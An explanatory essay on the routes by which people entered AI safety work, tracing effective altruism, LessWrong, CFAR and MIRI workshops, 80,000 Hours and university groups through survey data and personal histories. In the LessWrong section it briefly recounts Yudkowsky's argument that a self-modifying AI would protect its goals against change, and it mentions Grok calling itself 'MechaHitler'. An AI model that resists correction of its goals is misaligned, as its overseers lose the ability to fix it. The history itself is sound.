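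Some people hear the argument about AI and reject it. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the former journalist Dylan Matthews described going to an effective altruism conference in 2015, after writing about people who took well-paid jobs to fund global health charities. Most of the conversations there were about AI. Matthews wrote an article for Vox warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the poor and from animals. Matthews reasoned that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for it. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving and calls that judgement plainly wrong, largely because of how AI has developed since.

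People could also accept the argument and keep their jobs. At the same conference, Matthews met Amanda Askell, then a philosophy doctoral student, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Both took AI seriously, but neither moved to AI safety full-time until later. Askell went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Shlegeris founded the research group Redwood Research. In its early years, the movement emphasized donations more than careers, so members could change cause just by donating elsewhere.

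### How many members changed cause

In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people whether the cause they prioritised had changed since they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Most of them described their earlier cause, and 57% of those answers, sorted by hand, named global poverty. Climate change came next with 11%. In a separate question, respondents had to choose one of five broad causes: global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future, "meta" work such as building the movement, or something else. Of all respondents, 40.8% chose the long-term future, compared with 53% of those who had switched.

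These percentages set limits on how many of the people who chose the long-term future had begun with global poverty, though they do not show the number directly. The table gives those limits per 1,000 respondents, assuming that the percentages apply to the same group of people.

| Group | Calculation | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched cause | 1,000 × 0.42 | 420 |
| Switched, having begun with global poverty | 420 × 0.57 | 239 |
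| Switched, and now chose the long-term future | 420 × 0.53 | 223 |
| Chose the long-term future, including people who never switched | 1,000 × 0.408 | 408 |

If where people started had no bearing on where they ended up, 57% of the 223 switchers who chose the long-term future would have come from global poverty. That is 127 people, and the share is

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.57 \times 0.53}{0.408} \approx 0.31$$

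or about 31%. At the other extreme, all 223 could have come from poverty, which gives 223/408, or about 55%. For the minimum, note that 239 and 223 add up to 462, which is 42 more than the number of switchers. At least 42 people must therefore be in both groups, and 42/408 is about 10%.

The true share is probably somewhat above 31%, because people who switched to the long-term future must have started with another cause, and global poverty was by far the most common one. But about 45% of those who chose the long-term future had never switched causes.

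The share of people who began with poverty and later moved on is harder to estimate. Of the respondents who chose global poverty in 2019, 84% had never changed cause, but this figure leaves out people who had left poverty, because they appear under other causes. Out of every 1,000 respondents, 408 chose the long-term future, so at most 592 chose poverty, and at most 84% of those, about 497, had been with it all along. Another 239 had begun with poverty and left. At least 32% or so of the respondents who began with poverty had therefore moved on (239 of at most 736). The share among everyone who ever joined because of poverty may be lower, because people who quietly give to malaria charities have little reason to fill in a survey about effective altruism.

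Like the survey's other results, these figures are for effective altruists, few of whom were AI safety researchers. The long-term future category includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI risk. Nearly half of those who gave top priority to climate change also chose the long-term future. Among people who had started with poverty and now had a single top priority on a more detailed list, AI risk was the most common choice, but well under half chose it.

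People who first prioritized global poverty were also not necessarily drawn into effective altruism by it. Someone who discovered the movement through LessWrong in 2012 might well have put global poverty first for a year, because it was the movement's leading cause and had the best-tested charities. The survey would count her as having switched from global poverty, although no health charity had brought her in.

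### Supporting both causes

Many members support work on both AI and poverty, so the word "switching" can mislead. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level, a net gain of 29. For poverty, 9 raised it and 17 lowered it, a net loss of 8. So at least 19 of the 36 who raised AI did not lower poverty from a top or near-top priority. Some still rated poverty highly, and others may never have done so.

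Poverty fell further as the single top cause. About 19% of the group stopped ranking it first, while 6% started to. Another 13% started ranking AI first, while 7% stopped. New members cannot explain the change, since the group contained the same people both times, but it leaves out anyone who lost interest in between.

Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risk about as highly as global health and poverty, which had been well ahead in 2015. About 70% rated each cause as a top or near-top priority, so at least 40% rated both that highly. AI was a top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. Agreement with longtermism had fallen slightly since 2022, while support for AI work had grown. One reader of the results suggested that many members now expect dangerous AI within ten years, in which case concern for people alive today is enough reason to worry about it.

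When the 2024 survey asked how the movement should divide its resources, more engaged respondents allocated an average of 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people alive now, while less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%. Members may change their minds as they become more involved, or those who prefer global health may leave. These explanations cannot be distinguished with a single survey.

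### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky, the best-known person to have gone from global health to AI, started GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016, Karnofsky wrote that charities got very little feedback on whether they were helping anyone. He hoped that GiveWell's measurement and openness would improve this. Also in 2007, he began meeting people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told him about Yudkowsky's warnings and Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk.

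Karnofsky found the subject fascinating. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible and saw no particular reason to assume that it would share human values, but he did not think this should affect his work. He knew of no impressive experts who endorsed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and he took this to mean that good counterarguments probably existed. The institute's staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. Many of its supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity in the world, but he rejected this argument.

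He also had a technical objection. Yudkowsky's institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals by acting in the world. Karnofsky thought it might instead be a "tool", which gives users information and leaves the decisions to them, as a map program does when it suggests a route. He published these criticisms at length on LessWrong in 2012.

At this stage, the outlook behind GiveWell made him less receptive to AI risk. He trusted people who tried something, saw how it went and adjusted, and work on a machine that did not exist offered no such feedback. But he kept returning to the question because of his work at GiveWell. By 2011 he was getting more enquiries about whether to donate to the institute, and GiveWell was setting up GiveWell Labs, a branch for ideas that did not fit its test of "proven, cost-effective, scalable". The branch later became Open Philanthropy.

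Karnofsky's view changed between 2013 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and learned that their colleagues mostly ignored the risk without having concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers among them used his own argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He decided that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he could infer very little from the experts' silence.

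Progress in machine learning also influenced him. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made agents look easier to build than tools, and modern neural networks were much harder to inspect than he had expected. He also came to think better of effective altruists. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, and called his changed social circle a relatively minor factor. It may have mattered more than he thought, since people are not very good at judging how much their friends influence them.

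By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. He later argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century could be the most important in human history, and he discussed that argument in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*.

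By his own account, the reception of a book and the state of machine learning convinced him that AI was dangerous, rather than his work comparing health charities. But GiveWell had given him an organisation and a position from which he could redirect a great deal of money once he changed his mind.

### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra's path is closer to the usual account, at least at first. She told 80,000 Hours that she read *The Life You Can Save* when she was about 13, around the time it came out, found GiveWell through it, and then began reading blogs by effective altruists. At Berkeley she studied electrical engineering and computer science, helped found the effective altruism group, and co-taught a student-run course in which the class voted on where to give $5,000 supplied by GiveWell. An internship at GiveWell led to a job in July 2016 at Open Philanthropy, where she was the first research employee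 hired specifically for that organization.

Cotra had originally expected to take a well-paid job and donate much of her salary. In her later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that she chose GiveWell largely because nobody else had thought as deeply about which charities were best, and because Karnofsky was there. Compassion for distant strangers had drawn her to effective altruism, as had its intellectual depth and extremely strict honesty. GiveWell kept a public list of its mistakes and refused to run donation-matching schemes because it thought they misled donors. Cotra came to believe that she had underestimated how much her motivation depended on this depth and honesty. Neither quality is specific to global health, and a person who likes them could be just as happy in AI research.

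Her early work at Open Philanthropy covered more than AI. According to her biography there, her projects included whether cage-free housing is really better for hens and how much good an extra home does in a city like San Francisco.

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) traced her interest in AI timelines to a 2016 blog post by Karnofsky. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Cotra was already a fan of LessWrong, so she had probably come across AI risk before, but she had never really thought about when such AI might arrive. The post persuaded her to take seriously the possibility that it might arrive fairly soon.

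Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers gave Cotra a more specific argument. If a neural network about the size of a human brain would be transformative, one can estimate how much computation it would take to train, and that amount looked affordable within a couple of decades. When Cotra examined the argument closely in 2019, she became more sceptical, because the advisers had different versions of it in mind and the answer depended heavily on how much experience a network needs before it is clear whether a change has improved its performance. Comments on an early draft of her report then removed some of her doubts. She released the report in September 2020.

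Open Philanthropy planned to increase its spending and had to decide how much should go to global health, farm animals and the long-term future, a kind of decision familiar to any GiveWell analyst. It wanted the report because one of the most important unknowns in that decision was when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra therefore changed causes partly because of her job, two or three years after she took it. She later ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants. She has since moved to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, where she studies how people might lose control of advanced AI.

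Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if she had graduated in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have done the MATS fellowship and tried to join an AI safety group. She would still have read Singer's book first. But by 2022 AI safety had its own training programmes and employers, so GiveWell would no longer have been the obvious place for someone who wanted to think hard about how to do good.

### People who took up both together

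For some people, concern about global health and concern about AI risk developed together, or AI risk came first. Karnofsky recalled in the Open Philanthropy account that the group he began meeting in 2007 mostly wrote about rationality, and that altruism did not seem to be its main interest. In 2010, LessWrong published an article urging readers to give generously and effectively, and then held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Its readers had been discussing AI risk for some time, so those who went on to support GiveWell moved from AI risk to global health giving, the reverse of the usual order.

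In GiveWell's first year, Shulman was already arguing for work on AI as a way to do the most good. Karnofsky had taken up a different problem, but he later came to admire how critically Shulman read research, and compared it to GiveWell's own approach.

As a doctoral student in philosophy, Beckstead campaigned publicly for giving to people in poverty while writing a thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. An extract won a Future of Humanity Institute contest in 2011, two years before Beckstead finished the thesis. Someone who knew only about the campaigning would have seen Beckstead as a global health advocate who later moved to existential risk.

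## LessWrong and the rationalist community

LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on AI before he started the site, so its readers did not have to come to the subject through global health charity. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and turned to good reasoning in general only after years of failing to interest people in AI.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning

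The institute originally meant to build a superhuman AI itself. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission changed between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

Yudkowsky later argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would protect its goals. His example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want anyone to die. The AI's builders would therefore have to get its goals right before it became powerful.

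In 2011 Yudkowsky was trying to turn this argument into mathematics, and one of the obstacles was a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write $\vdash P$ for "the system proves $P$" and $\Box P$ for the statement that the system can prove $P$. For any consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic,

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

A proof system that could prove its own reliability on every subject could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Suppose an AI wants to replace itself with an improved version that acts only when it can prove an action safe. The AI needs to establish that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe, but it can't do this in general if both use the same proof system. Such problems call for logicians, so in its early research programmes MIRI looked for mathematicians more than for people who could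 train neural networks.

Few people wanted to help at first, and Yudkowsky said in a 2011 interview that after a few years of trying to get others involved, he had decided to go back and explain the basics. He thought people could not weigh the case for working on AI until they understood certain errors of judgement, such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a small number of victims as about a large number. In a study he often cited, people offered roughly $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and hardly more to save 200,000. He joked that with such an audience, saving the world could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases.

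Yudkowsky stated his motive openly in an early LessWrong essay, now online as Read the Sequences' *Rationality*. He wrote that after years of getting bogged down at the institute, he gave up and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In programming, to recurse is to solve a problem by first solving a smaller version of it. Yudkowsky put off recruiting people to work on AI so that he could first train people to follow the argument. He accepted that many of them would take no interest in his project, and he urged supporters of different causes to stop arguing in most forums about whose was best.

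In the interview, Yudkowsky added that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began on the basics. This is a founder's impression, and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book on the singularity may also have helped. Yudkowsky said he chose problems by looking for high impact, high variance, points of leverage and few other people working on them. Effective altruists came to use a similar test, which asks how large, neglected and solvable a problem is, so LessWrong readers who later encountered effective altruism would have found much of the reasoning familiar.

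### From a story to a workshop

People who came to AI safety by this route usually began by reading. Yudkowsky's essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he launched with the economist Robin Hanson in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, he founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used the essays as its first content. The essays are called the Sequences because he grouped them into sets for people to read in order.

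Many readers discovered the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In it, a scientifically trained Harry runs experiments on magic. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan, Yudkowsky said that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. A diagram could help someone understand a theorem about probability, he said, but he needed a story to show what using it felt like.

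The novel was still the most common way people had found LessWrong in the site's 2024 user survey, almost ten years after the last chapter. Of those who answered, 21.9% had come through the novel, 17.3% through Scott Alexander's blog, 12.7% through a friend and only 5% from an effective altruism site. The novel is mainly about reasoning, so a reader could discover the community well before she first thought seriously about AI risk.

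The EA Forum post *Read the Sequences* credits the Sequences and the novel with drawing in many people who do very valuable work in effective altruism. This is one member's impression and is not specifically about AI safety. The 2024 survey gives a better idea of how involved readers later became.

| Step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 41% |
| Had posted or commented on LessWrong | 67% |
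| Had been to a LessWrong meetup | 35% |
| Had been to a full workshop of the kind CFAR runs | 7% |
| Had found a job or an employee through the community | 13% |

These shares are probably higher than they would be among all readers, because enthusiasts are more likely to fill in a long survey, and more than a quarter of respondents had written a post that reached the front page. The jobs in the last row could be in any field, and some of the people counted there were employers. Even so, one in eight is a lot for a website, and suggests that the community also worked as a professional network.

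The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run workshops since 2012. Participants spend several days learning techniques such as goal-factoring, in which a person lists the goals a habit serves and looks for a better way to reach each one. Between 2015 and 2018, CFAR spent only a small part of its effort finding people for MIRI, but its staff watched for promising participants at ordinary workshops and ran a summer fellowship to bring talented people to MIRI.

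Recruitment became more direct in February 2018, when MIRI and CFAR began a series of workshops for programmers and computer scientists. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, California, combining reasoning techniques with discussion of when powerful AI might arrive and where the technical problems lie. There were about nine workshops a year, with around 15 participants each. One MIRI employee, well known among functional programmers, had attended eight or ten of them, partly to learn which arguments persuaded experienced programmers.

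The workshops also served as job interviews. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a participant named Arthur described being rejected half a week after attending. The recruiter told him that the four-day workshop had made the difference by confirming an earlier guess that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately. MIRI was therefore selecting people who already had some background in the subject, and some of those it hired might have entered the field another way.

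As of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning more of these workshops. In early 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and communicating with the public. The programmes described here mostly brought in people who are now several years into their careers.

### What CFAR's alumni did next

CFAR (2017) published case studies of former workshop participants who worked on existential risk, especially AI safety. For each one, it compared what the person had done with a guess about what they would have done without CFAR. This is the right comparison for a causal claim, but nobody can check the guess. CFAR also chose these people because they were already doing relevant work, so the cases can show how a workshop might change someone's path but not how often it does.

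Later, CFAR surveyed all its alumni and interviewed some who seemed to be doing especially important work. By one reader's count, the report identified 159 alumni whose expected impact had increased and about 22 with very high impact whose path CFAR had affected. That reader asked whether "affected" was based on anything stricter than the alumni's own word. Neither figure is a count of AI safety researchers, though CFAR cared most about AI safety by then.

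CFAR also had a reason to look for such effects, because around the end of 2017 it was raising money by arguing that more free workshops would ease the shortage of AI safety talent. It acknowledged that it was hard to know what alumni would have done otherwise. Even if all 22 cases are real, they are a small fraction of CFAR's alumni, though a large number relative to the AI safety field of the time, which had at most a few hundred full-time posts.

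### How many readers work on AI safety

LessWrong's user surveys are a natural source for the number of readers who work on AI safety. The latest published results are from the 2024 survey, which drew 279 responses. A volunteer ran another survey that closed in January 2026 and planned to publish an analysis later that month, according to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). LessWrong's *Surveys* still listed no results from it in June 2026.

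The 2024 survey questions closest to whether respondents worked on AI safety were about profession and community. AI was the main field of work or study for 15.4% of respondents (41 people), almost the same share as in 2023. That figure includes people who build AI products and have nothing to do with safety, but leaves out safety researchers who gave their field as mathematics or philosophy and policy staff who gave theirs as law. On the community question, 23.8% (62 people) considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and 28.8% said they "sorta" were. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and many people follow the subject without working on it. A fair guess is that between a twentieth and a fifth of respondents worked on AI safety.

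Even if all 62 survey respondents who described themselves as members of the alignment community had worked in the field, they would have filled fewer than 6% of the 1,104 posts in McAleese's 2025 count. This is weak evidence about LessWrong's importance, because so few readers took the survey. Responses fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020, rose to 558 in 2023, and then halved. The organiser attributed the latest drop partly to promoting the survey less.

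The EA Survey may undercount the people LessWrong brought to AI safety. The share of its respondents whose first contact with effective altruism was through LessWrong has fallen since 2014. But in 2024, 43.4% of respondents to LessWrong's own survey did not consider themselves members of effective altruism, and researchers who came from this group would be missing from the EA Survey.

LessWrong's activity had declined by 2015, and a new team relaunched the site in 2017. By 2023 posts about AI alignment had come to dominate much of it. Survey respondents rated this change's effect on the world 6.7 out of 10 on average, and they often named AI content as the best or worst thing about LessWrong. In 2010 a new reader may have come for the Harry Potter novel and discovered AI risk on the site, but by 2023 a new reader could easily have come because she was already worried about AI.

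### Members of LessWrong and the long-term future

In the 2019 EA Survey, LessWrong members were more likely than other effective altruists to choose the long-term future. Rethink Priorities estimated the gap at 19.8 percentage points, holding other variables constant, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 27. For example, if an effective altruist outside LessWrong had a 37% chance of choosing the long-term future, a similar person who belonged to LessWrong would have a chance of about 57%.

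Members also had 2.5 times the odds of rating AI risk as the top priority, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, hypothetically, 20% of non-members gave AI risk the top rating, their odds would be 0.25. Members' odds would then be 0.625, meaning about 38% of them gave it the top rating.

The model of broad causes explained only about 15% of the variation in effective altruists' choices. The difference of 20 points could still be real, but most of the variation comes from factors outside the model. Many of the variables also overlapped. Someone who belongs to LessWrong is more likely to use the EA Forum or to have had career coaching from 80,000 Hours, which was itself associated with a 15-point increase. This overlap makes it hard to tell from a regression how much of the difference to attribute to each.

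The larger problem is that the survey did not measure what people believed before they joined LessWrong, so it cannot show whether joining changed their views. A student might first think about AI when she reads the Sequences, while an engineer might have worried about it since childhood and joined LessWrong to find people who would discuss it. The survey would record both as members who favour the long-term future, even though LessWrong changed only the student's mind. Comparing members with non-members of the same age and politics does not help, because the two groups may have held different beliefs before the members joined.

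The survey also covered only people who had joined effective altruism, so it missed LessWrong readers who found the case for AI risk unconvincing and never joined. If many such readers existed, the comparison would overstate how persuasive LessWrong was. The question was also about priorities, so even if LessWrong caused the entire 20-point difference, that would not mean an additional fifth of members went to work on AI safety.

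### Nate Soares and Victoria Krakovna

Personal accounts show the order of events, which the regression does not. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), described his path in a January 2014 LessWrong post. He had decided at 14 to save the world and spent nine years on other ideas for doing so without coming across existential risk. He read the Sequences about a year before writing the post.

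He took some months to accept the implications. In the summer of 2013, while working as a software engineer at Google, he began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics. He worked through textbooks on MIRI's reading list and reviewed them on LessWrong, where the institute's staff could see how quickly he was learning. That December MIRI invited him to the first two days of a workshop on logic, probability and reflection, the area that includes Löb's theorem, and said he could stay longer if it went well. It did, and he became a research associate and then, in 2014, a full-time researcher. By mid-2015 he was running the institute.

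LessWrong seems to have drawn Soares into the field, since he had the motive and the technical ability for a decade but did not know about the problem. He might still have learned of it from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and reached many people outside the rationalist community. In that case, LessWrong brought him in a year or two earlier. That mattered in such a small field, and without the reading list and the workshop he would have had no obvious way to move from Google to full-time research on the problem.

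Victoria Krakovna organised LessWrong meetups in Boston, studied for a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, and in 2014 co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. She has been a research scientist at DeepMind since 2016.

In a LessWrong post from January 2016, Krakovna wrote that she had avoided a doctorate in computer science partly because she worried about speeding up AI. She somewhat regretted this and now thought it was a mistake, since one more researcher would hardly change the pace of such a large field, while a worried researcher could influence colleagues and learn what the real technical problems were. Her concern about AI therefore came before her training in machine learning, and at first it kept her away from the part of academia where she could have been most useful. Other readers may have avoided the field for the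 same reason and never returned to it.

Krakovna's institute also influenced people on other routes. It organised the conference in early 2015 that settled Holden Karnofsky's doubts about AI risk.

### The argument about transhumanism

Some critics trace this route back much further than LessWrong. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) and much of the work on its safety grew out of a group of related movements. They call these movements TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and the extropians were an optimistic, largely libertarian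 branch of that movement in the 1990s.

Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the extropians' mailing list, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Gebru and Torres then follow the same people, ideas and donors into the later movements. They conclude that all seven movements share a hope of reaching utopia through technology, and that this hope is a main reason companies are trying to build general AI. In their view, people who fear such AI and people who want to speed it up disagree only about how to reach that utopia. They would rather see developers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

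Much of this history is accurate. The *Timeline of AI safety*, which is not critical of the field, describes AI safety between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism and names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both made their money in technology, as key funders. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which gave the field one of its central terms, appeared in a journal recently renamed from the *Journal of Transhumanism*. But some of the ideas predate the extropian mailing list by decades. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

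The replies are mostly about whether the seven movements belong together. In a 2023 response to earlier versions of the argument, Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, objected that it turned a varied set of philosophies into something like a conspiracy and ignored the left-wing tradition of thinking about the future. Ozy Brennan, a writer close to effective altruism, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the label lumps together people who want very different things. Some want to stop the development of general AI, while others want to speed it up. The investor Marc Andreessen has happily described himself as a TESCREAList while campaigning against restrictions on AI.

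Another objection is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent regression, which works regardless of his views. Gebru and Torres can reasonably reply that origins still affect which questions people ask and which harms they overlook. But showing this requires evidence about what today's researchers study and neglect, which tracing the origins of their ideas cannot provide.

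The argument is largely right about where the early vocabulary and institutions of AI safety came from. It explains much less about how individual researchers arrived, because people can take up a problem without sharing the philosophy of those who named it. LessWrong's 2024 survey allows a rough test, since it asked about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, which was a favourite extropian cause. Only 5% of respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 25% wanted to but had not got round to it or could not do so where they lived, and 30% did not want to. Transhumanist hopes are clearly much more common on LessWrong than in the general population, but many of its readers do not share this one. Soares wrote that he had missed the whole idea of an intelligence explosion until he read the Sequences.

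## Career advice, student groups and research fellowships

LessWrong relied mostly on readers finding it, while the organisations that started in Oxford at about the same time recruited people, first for charity and later for AI safety. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a survey much like its 2020 one, asking 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya, a grantmaker there, published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A quarter of respondents named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, well ahead of any writer or website.

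### From a talk on charity to a talk on careers

Benjamin Todd, who led 80,000 Hours for its first ten years, described its beginnings in an oral history that the organization recorded in 2022. He arrived at Oxford caring mainly about climate change. Around 2009 he attended the college event where the philosopher Toby Ord gave the talk that launched Giving What We Can.

Ord explained the quality-adjusted life year, or one year of healthy life. Britain's health service would pay about £20,000 for one. Ord argued that some programmes could provide a healthy year for a tenth of that, others for a hundredth, and the very best perhaps for a thousandth. About a week later Todd signed the Giving What We Can pledge, becoming the first member who was not a founder or a friend of the founders.

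Todd thought that if one charity does a thousand times as much good as another, a person could do a thousand times as much good by working for the right one. At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, he and William MacAskill found that they were both planning a talk on which careers do the most good, so they wrote one together.

MacAskill and Todd gave the talk in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people. MacAskill argued for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Todd then argued that research, government policy and advocacy could do even more good, though he says nobody remembered that half. By his count, about six people in the audience completely changed their careers. One of them, Richard Batty, suggested starting an organisation, and that summer he, MacAskill and others set up High Impact Careers. In the autumn they renamed it 80,000 Hours, which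 is roughly the number of hours in a working life.

The new organisation recruited at Oxford's freshers' fair, using a poster to ask students whether a doctor or a banker has more impact. Some students were annoyed, but many signed up. In November MacAskill argued on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that bankers who donate can do more good than charity workers.

AI plays no part in this story up to the end of 2011, but global health was not the only cause. Todd recalls that his first donation went to a campaign to cut Britain's carbon emissions.

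### How 80,000 Hours turned to AI

According to the EA Forum's history of 80,000 Hours, the organisation put less weight on earning to give from about 2015 and more on direct work in research, advocacy and policy. This made the choice of problem much more important, since someone who chooses a doctorate has to stay with one subject for years.

80,000 Hours has had AI at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016, according to its post *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It also published advice about other problems until 20 March 2025, when its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

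80,000 Hours said that AGI might arrive within a decade, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled. It kept its old articles online but did not expect to publish new ones unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would be more selective about the jobs outside AI that it listed on its job board, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. It said its values had not changed and were still deeply informed by effective altruism.

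Parts of 80,000 Hours had focused on AI long before the announcement. According to its *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, and its headhunting had always concentrated on AI because it had too few staff to cover anything else. The announcement affected the articles and the podcast more, because they had covered many subjects. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer to effective altruism accepted that the decision might be justified, but regretted that 80,000 Hours had narrowed a broad introduction to the movement's ideas with so little consultation.

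In January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" in its statement with "AGI within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it did not return to broader advice. The new edition of its career guide, due in bookshops in May 2026, adds two chapters on AI. Its *Half-year update* on late 2025 describes one of them as explaining why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

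The audience of 80,000 Hours has also changed. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its material in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. An October 2025 film about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" had over three million views within months, from people most of whom had probably never heard Ord's argument about healthy years of life.

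### Student groups

The first groups formed around Giving What We Can's events in Oxford, and MacAskill gave the careers talk at many other universities. By Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, universities in several countries had groups, but the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit given to all effective altruism groups.

University groups together had 65 to 75%, so the four had at least 53% of that share (40/75) and perhaps as much as 85% (55/65). Rose added in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the four had the great majority of the credit that went to groups at the top 15 universities, and thought that places such as Princeton and MIT might have room for much more.

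Some of this concentration is probably because the survey relied on its advisers' contacts. A good group at a less famous university could have sent several people into AI safety without any adviser noticing. The student groups also covered effective altruism in general, so their members might be interested in malaria, farm animals or AI.

Separate AI safety groups became common in the early 2020s. Asya's article includes short career histories of people she thinks are doing important work, and two of them show the change at Harvard. When Gabe arrived as a first-year student, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk. Harvard had no formal AI safety group, so he joined the seven to ten people who met each week in a dining hall to talk about such risks. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and then joined OpenAI. By the time Adam arrived, the team was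 running a reading group based on a course called AI Safety Fundamentals. He thought the people were extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. He now works at Redwood Research.

A student can join a group like this without any interest in effective altruism. The 25% who credited a university group in the 2023 survey include both kinds, and the published figures do not separate them.

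Organisers have a strong reason to keep recruiting. Asya argues that persuading one equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety is almost as good as having a second career to spend on it. *Now what*, a LessWrong post sympathetic to this reasoning, calls it effective altruism's "pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

### Does this count as coming through global health?

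Suppose a computer science student found 80,000 Hours through a web search in 2024, read its articles on AI, spoke to an adviser and got a job in AI safety. Did she come to the field through global health charity?

There is a reasonable case that she did. MacAskill co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and Todd was a member of Giving What We Can before he led 80,000 Hours. Many of the first people to take the advice were already involved in Giving What We Can. The method also came from there, since the claim that some careers do a thousand times as much good as others is Ord's claim about charities applied to jobs. Without the interest in global health, the website she found would probably not have existed.

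The organisation began in global health charity, but there is a case that she did not come to AI safety that way. By 2024 it had ranked AI first for eight years, and she was persuaded by what she read about AI. She may never have come across an argument about global health, and she may give nothing to charity.

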